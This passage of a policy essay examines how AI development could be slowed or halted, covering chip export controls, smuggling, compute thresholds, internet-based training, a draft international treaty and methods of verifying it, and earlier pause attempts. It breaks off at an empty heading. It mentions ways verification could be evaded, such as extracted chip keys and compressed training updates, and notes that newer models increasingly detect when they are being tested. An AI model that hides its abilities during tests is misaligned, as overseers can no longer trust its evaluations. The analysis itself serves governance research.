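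Butler (2026) reported that under the rules that followed in January 2026, officials considered each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, and the government took a 25 per cent charge. Newsday reported that an outside laboratory also had to review the chips before export. Shipments were held up at first because the Chinese authorities had not cleared them.

All this time, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026), but this did not stop those companies from renting them.

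The United States did not restrict companies based in China from renting AI chips in foreign data centres until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne reports that foreign data centres supplying a lot of compute to these companies have 90 days to get an American licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the data centre there belongs to an American company. The new rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced for eighteen months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

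### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or reached the wrong buyers. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. With adjustments for false allegations and chips that never reached China, this gives about 530,000. The second, an independent calculation from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives 700,000. The two estimates are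 encouragingly close, but both rely on guesses about a trade that its participants hide.

Other evidence also suggests smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

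Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.9 million. If its stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide sales of AI compute have grown, the smuggled chips added about six months of growth, a modest gain for a country trying to catch up.

The same leak would be disastrous under a halt. The largest training run on record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 660,000 H100s could repeat it in 22 days. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but a single group with 5 per cent of them could do it in about fourteen months. However, smugglers currently divert chips from a legal trade of millions a year, so a halt that also shrank this trade would leave them less to divert.

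### Chinese chips

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and that each is much weaker. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100.

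Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled memory equal to ten times China's own supply would raise that to only 11 per cent.

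By then the main constraint will increasingly be the logic dies. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

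The gap is smaller in some respects. Huawei connects 384 chips into a single system, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, so it can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its chips are also cheaper, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's do only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A government that badly wanted compute could pay the difference, if its factories could make enough chips.

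Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese companies have begun to train models on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If each chip was as fast as an Ascend 950, the cluster would equal 25,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the compute at New Carlisle. That is small by American standards but would be enough to train a useful model without any chips the United States could withhold.

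In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported. Huawei has a commercial interest in making this claim, and its production figures don't support it. DeepSeek's experience doesn't support it either, because using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, according to the research company SemiAnalysis.

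### Denying, delaying and keeping a lead

If the controls were meant to deny China advanced AI, they have failed, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. But the United States never consistently tried to deny China compute. Nvidia legally sold Chinese companies almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the 2025 ban, and renting chips remained legal for another year and a half. The failure of a leaky, frequently reversed policy is weak evidence about what a strict one would do.

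The effect on timing is harder to judge because nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. If they would have matched American companies, the controls have delayed them by about seven months. The delay is shorter if they would have been behind anyway, for lack of money or experience, and longer if they would have taken the lead.

A rough calculation suggests that compute alone doesn't determine how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold gap equals about fifteen months of growth, twice the actual lag. Chinese developers seem to have made up the difference by using efficient methods and distillation, and by concentrating more on a few projects. The controls probably caused some delay, most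 likely months rather than years.

The controls have done best at preserving the American lead. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The models came close but did not quite catch up, and the compute advantage remains enormous. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. More compute lets American companies serve more customers, run more experiments and use more AI agents, even when a Chinese model does nearly as well on a test. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though China's smaller market for paid software may explain some of the difference.

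The controls on manufacturing equipment have probably contributed more to this lead than the controls on chips. A smuggler can hide a server in a shipment of other goods, but an extreme ultraviolet machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. The equipment controls were also reversed less often. Their main drawback will come later if they push China into building a complete supply chain of its own, which no foreign government could then restrict. China's ban on buying the H20 suggests it is willing to go without some compute now to build one.

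But a lead for one country does little to prevent AGI. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so most of the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China went to someone else, usually an American company. The controls may therefore have slowed AI in China and slightly sped it up in the United States. For anyone hoping to stop AGI, they are useful as evidence that a few governments can limit a great power to a small fraction of the world's compute for several years, against its will and without a war.

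### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws require extra precautions from developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

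California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar rules from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for reporting.

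None of these laws forbids training a model above the threshold. Developers that cross it take on extra duties, but can build as large a model as they like if they carry them out. The European Commission can still order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, trained over the internet (2024) | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet (2026) | 5 × 10²³ |
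| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **EU threshold** | **10²⁵** |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **California and New York thresholds** | **10²⁶** |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Critics object that compute is a poor guide to danger because methods keep improving. GPT-4 is above the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher on tests, used only a third of the threshold amount. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing, with Grok 4 using fifty times the European threshold, so a fixed threshold stops distinguishing frontier models from the rest.

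None of the thresholds counts the compute used to answer questions, though California's law does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that reasons for longer before it answers can solve harder problems. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the compute for that answer rises about a thousandfold, but its official training total stays the same. At OpenAI, running models for users took about as much compute as research and training in 2025.

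These objections matter less while the thresholds only determine who has to write reports. A developer can calculate a model's training FLOP before training starts, whereas it can't test the model for dangerous abilities that early. The Commission can also change the European figure or designate a smaller model that worries it. But if a government used the same numbers to ban models, a threshold that was out of date by a factor of ten would allow the systems it was supposed to prevent.

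### Training over the internet

Governments could also lose sight of training runs if developers no longer needed large data centres. Several groups have trained models on computers in many places, connected by ordinary internet links. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest such run that anyone could join. The model has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

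Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. He also notes that only about 20 participants were training it at a time, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. These are expensive data-centre chips, so the run still depended on the usual supply chain even though it was geographically spread out. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a run that was closer to a volunteer effort. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model at 63 per cent of a data centre's efficiency.

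Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in internet training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute rose only about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which would mean internet training isn't catching up. But two runs are too few to establish a trend.

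Epoch AI thinks a frontier-scale training run over the internet is technically feasible, but that gathering enough chips would be harder. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. A network with its peak power could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4. If people put as much money into AI training as they have into Bitcoin mining machines, about $30 billion, they could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Spreading the work out wastes compute, and a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much for the same result. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

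Large companies could spread their training across several sites for a different reason, to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This would make a limit on the size of individual data centres harder to apply, but it wouldn't hide the project, because each site would still be enormous and easy to see.

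The Folding@home figure is probably the most useful of these comparisons for regulators. A government that closed every large data centre might still be unable to prevent a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Today such a run would produce a model far behind the frontier. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, in five years the same run could match one that would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, ten times as much as Grok 4. Methods would probably improve more slowly with the data centres closed, and a government could also reduce the size of the run it couldn't prevent by restricting sales of powerful graphics cards.

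## Draft treaties and whether a halt could be checked

A country that closed its own large data centres would still have to worry about hidden chips, better training methods and rivals abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a treaty meant to address all three. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, the nonprofit that wants an international halt. The treaty would stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. This is meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely.

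The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Both countries would have to consent to every important decision. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership. Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, while members could keep and use their chips under inspection.

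Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft's commentary points to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement with the United States.

### What the draft would forbid

The limits on training depend on how much compute a run uses.

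| Size of training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Small hobby models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list | Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok 4 |
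| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Upgrading a downloaded model |

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They set their ceiling slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which they consider near the state of the art in August 2025, so that improved methods would not immediately make the limit useless. The largest training runs already used far more compute than the ceiling would allow.

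Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban.

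Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

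The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own timetable for finding chips. According to an appendix, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth. Registering clusters of 100 would take until day 100, and clusters of 16 until the second year.

Because better methods could make up for limited compute, the draft would also ban research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. People could still work on AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs.

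### Enforcement and the way out

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country has no right to refuse a similar inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The veto is an odd gap in a treaty designed for governments that don't trust each other, although a blocked inspection would arouse suspicion and both countries would still have spies and satellites.

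Punishment would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and the other members would have promised in advance not to retaliate if it was justified. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. The threat is more believable against smaller countries.

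The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods work for superintelligence.

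A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could still be attacked. The commentary concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions the option of having American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips.

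### Whether the draft is already out of date

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. They warned that more capable AI or new ways of developing it could weaken the agreement, and acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

A year later, the first part of that verdict is harder to accept. The draft mainly controls the training of new models. According to its commentary, the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer just by running. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and anyone can download models a few months behind the best. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models. That would be more intrusive, and the draft covers it only in outline.

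The draft has supporters outside MIRI. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, names it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* as one of two deals the United States could try to negotiate with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would not be enough.

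Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could work up to a full agreement. They might start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then tell each other about their data centres and warn of large training runs. Limits would come only after they had tested the inspections. This is a sensible order for building trust, but the most advanced AI would keep improving during the early stages.

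### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification into three tasks: finding the compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming the results of tests on models. They assume that the violator is a rich and competent government.

For the first task, they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors can follow them from the factory. Secret data centres are harder to find because a developer can spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

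A chip could also report its location by sending coded replies to several servers in known places, which would time them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because someone who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

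The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because no one has tracked them from the start. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 or more H100s from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, much less than a fast charger for electric cars. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and undercover police to find these small clusters.

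A search that missed a few thousand chips could still keep cheats well behind today's frontier, provided that training methods did not improve. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If that is right and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, about 6,600 would still be missing. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, these could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days, but would need six years to repeat Grok 4's training.

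### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to distinguish permitted work from training. One approach is to audit chip use much like a company's accounts. The data centre records what every chip did and when, and inspectors check samples of the record and work out whether the chip time unaccounted for is enough to have trained a banned model.

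To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site with ten thousand chips, inspectors would need to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's work over a year. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

To check a sample, they could repeat the computation and compare the results. But the operator might be serving private customers or an army, and neither country would want its secrets on the other's computers. The repeat would therefore have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

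They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips must constantly exchange updates to the network's weights, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out only text. If each group of 128 chips could send one megabyte a second to the outside, it could still send a great deal of text. But an update for a network with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would be 200 gigabytes and take more than two days to send, and a training run needs many thousands of updates.

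This method would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see anyone's code. However, developers who train models over the internet have learned to compress their updates. If they compressed this update a hundredfold, sending it would take about half an hour. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty bans further research on such compression methods.

### Confirming test results

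Countries might also want to test each other's models, for instance to check that AI was not improving during a halt. Inspectors would have to be sure they were testing the real model rather than a weaker substitute, and the owner would need assurance that the inspectors could not steal it. Some Nvidia chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals only the agreed results. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions of this feature could withstand an attack by a determined government.

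Even a secure test may not reveal everything a model can do. Researchers cannot yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. An ordinary score would therefore not prove that nobody had cheated, though a surprisingly good one would be a reason to investigate.

The table shows how close each method is to use, based on the estimates of Scher and Thiergart and the commentary on the draft.

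| Method | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Count chips and keep them in place | Usable now, with access to sites |
| Satellite images and power records | Find large data centres | Usable now above about 10,000 H100s |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Expose secret projects | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Allow people to use models but not train them | Small changes to existing equipment |
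| Secure processors added to existing chips | Check each chip's work | Under two years to design and test, then time to install |
| Chips that resist tampering by governments | Monitor chips from a distance | Two to five years |
| Repeating declared work | Check an operator's records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, as long as they accepted intrusive visits in place of technology that isn't ready. Most of the methods they studied need years of development, so governments that want the option of a halt later would have to fund this work now, which they can do without deciding whether a halt is a good idea.

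### Why a treaty might have to ban research

Without a ban on research, the limits on compute would soon become too loose. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the largest safe cluster would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

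Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the same case in *Why a research ban?*. They observe that one paper, which introduced the transformer in 2017, began the rapid progress in language models. Nobody knows whether AI able to build smarter AI is one such breakthrough away or five. They concede that no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms in private. But they estimate that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies.

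The remaining 0.1 per cent could still matter. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so 0.1 per cent of them is 70, and the transformer paper had eight authors. But those eight had Google's computers, and could publish openly and hire whomever they liked. Seventy people working in secret without those advantages would probably achieve much less.

Scher, who helped write the draft, is less optimistic about deterrence in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. At a rate of threefold a year, a tenfold improvement in methods takes about 2.1 years. With a tenth of the effort, it would take about 21 years if progress were proportional to effort. It could come sooner, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work,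 so cutting their number by 90 per cent might reduce progress by less than 90 per cent.

### How inspectors could detect secret research

Research is harder to detect than training because it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored.

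Secret researchers would find it harder to use what they discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. To test or use a new method at scale, the researchers would need either a big hidden data centre or time on a monitored one. Inspectors at monitored sites could review training code for unfamiliar methods, which would at least stop cheats from using most of the world's chips.

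Scher lists 28 measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. Governments could pay informers and offer their families asylum. The American financial regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, AI programs could scan the code and inspectors could work on site, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

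A halt is easier to check while AI research depends on people. Perhaps tens of thousands have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a cheat will need only compute and a copy of a capable model. Governments would then lose the clues they can get when researchers change jobs, attend conferences or talk to journalists. They could monitor AI systems more closely than would be acceptable with people, but only on chips they had found. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

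Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shares the worry. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down. He warns that as methods improve, any compute outside an agreement becomes more powerful, which could limit how long countries that distrust each other would keep to the agreement.

### Intrusion, scientific freedom and vague limits

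The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher adds monitoring software, secure rooms without personal devices, and lie detectors, which he admits scientists have not shown to be reliable. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first obedient superintelligence. This is a strong reply to someone who would otherwise let the race continue, but a weaker one to someone who wants strict regulation of AI companies without international policing of ideas. Carlsmith thinks many kinds of international restraint would themselves tend to concentrate power, especially if they put the remaining AI research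 in one place.

Governments have restricted science before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The draft's commentary also cites past controls on encryption, but they are a weak precedent because they failed.

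Another, more humane precedent is an international centre that from 1994 helped to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Doing the same for AI researchers would be expensive, since Meta reportedly offered one of them $1.5 billion.

The most serious practical objection is that nobody can say exactly which research to ban. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors can hardly test. It allows research for particular applications and forbids research that makes general AI more capable, but the first often leads to the second. Google's researchers developed the transformer to translate languages, and it became the basis for today's large language models. Safety research can also advance general AI. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a safety technique, and it helped turn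 language models into popular products.

Under the draft, a technical body would decide such cases and change the boundary as the field developed. Governments do this for nuclear secrets, but nuclear weapons research is a smaller and more distinct field. An AI regulator would have to choose between allowing the next advance like the transformer and stopping a lot of harmless work. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will accept stopping harmless work, but people who consider the danger small will not, so much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk.

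*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a gentler alternative, limiting how much compute AI companies can devote to their own research. Officials would count the chips used for research and would not have to judge the ideas being tested. This could slow known companies considerably, because they test their ideas on large numbers of chips, but it would do little about the half of new methods that need fewer than eight chips.

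### Aguirre's narrower proposal

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI should never be autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. He would legally cap the compute used to train a model and the speed at which it can run, and make developers strictly liable for any harm caused by systems that combine all three properties. He would also leave most research alone, and companies could still build powerful tools that don't combine all three.

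His suggested cap on training is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have been legal. This cap would be much easier to adopt and check than MIRI's, because companies could accept it without giving up their existing business and a government would need to watch only the very largest data centres.

Aguirre's plan would also achieve less than MIRI's. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP five years from now would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect. The line between a tool and an AGI is no clearer than the line between permitted and forbidden research, and companies already sell general models that work by themselves for hours. Aguirre's plan could shape AI and might delay AGI by a few years, but holding AGI off for decades would probably require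 something like MIRI's controls on research.

### What would happen when a halt ended

Critics of a halt predict that progress would leap forward afterwards. Suppose a five-year halt stopped only large training runs. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times as large at the end, and if training methods kept improving threefold a year, they would be 243 times as efficient. The first company to resume could then train a model with the equivalent of about 24,000 times as much compute as before. People call this stored-up progress an overhang. Nobody would have studied the models in between, and society would have had no time to adjust to them.

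The other prediction is that progress would not resume for a very long time. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI advances through steady improvements in chips and rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum, and investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse in funding. Progress would then depend on better chips alone. If chips double in power every two years, they would take more than four and a half years to provide the fivefold growth in computing power that the largest training runs now gain in one. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and would rather go ahead now.

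The two predictions cannot both come true in full, because chips pile up only if someone keeps paying for them, and in wolajacy's account the investors have left. Both could come partly true if spending on chips fell while a few researchers kept finding better methods cheaply.

The MIRI draft would greatly reduce the overhang. It lets the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and it bans research on better chips and training methods. If the stock of chips grew by 5 per cent a year and a tenth of the research survived, the combined gain after five years would be about 2.2-fold instead of 24,000-fold. A ban on large training runs, with no limits on chips or research, would increase the overhang.

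The draft treaty would leave existing chips intact. A country that abandoned the treaty could use 100,000 H100s to exceed the training limit in about three hours, then continue from roughly where development had stopped. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy their chips and chip factories, which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running existing AI were worth the risk of keeping the chips.

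If the halt ended by agreement, the technical body could raise the limit gradually. Tripling it every six months would take it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years, with time to study the models at each step. A sudden collapse of the treaty would not allow time for that study.

The terms that reduce the overhang would also make an AI winter more likely. Investors would have little reason to fund models that nobody could train, and chip designers would move to other work. Even the slow improvement that wolajacy expects to continue would largely stop. Companies could still earn money from the models they had, so the industry would shrink but not disappear.

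Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) dismisses the fear that AI development would never restart after a halt. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters think. The history of AI supports her, since funding has recovered from two AI winters. The long gap in American reactor building is less reassuring, because people knew all along what reactors could do.

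The draft's voting rules may be a greater obstacle to restarting than lost investment. The United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could permanently raise the training limit. Either could therefore keep the limit in place for as long as the treaty lasted, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow a restart. The other could leave the treaty, but only after giving up its large chip clusters. So a halt meant to be temporary could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

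## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

No government has adopted a treaty like the one MIRI proposed, but since 2023 campaigners, employees and company heads have tried milder ways of slowing AI. These attempts are the closest thing to experiments on whether anyone can slow it. The useful questions about each are what people asked for, who agreed, how the agreement was enforced, and whether any company changed its plans.

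### Requests from outside the companies

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk, who signed in March 2023, the same month he incorporated the AI company xAI. The letter had no legal force, and no leading company announced a pause.

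OpenAI may have accidentally come closest to complying with the letter. In April 2023, Altman, who had not signed it, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. This pause probably just reflected OpenAI's own schedule, though an observer might have credited it to the letter. The same doubt about the cause applies to every voluntary delay since then.

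Amodei still thinks the letter came too early for researchers to make good use of a pause. He compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could have used 2023 to learn to track chips, train inspectors and decide what counts as a large training run. None of that work depends on how capable the models are. Governments could also have done it without a pause, so this is a stronger argument for early preparation than for the letter.

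In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below certain thresholds. But the promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but none of them ran a leading AI company, and the companies carried on. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but neither proposal had become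 law.

### A request from the companies' own staff

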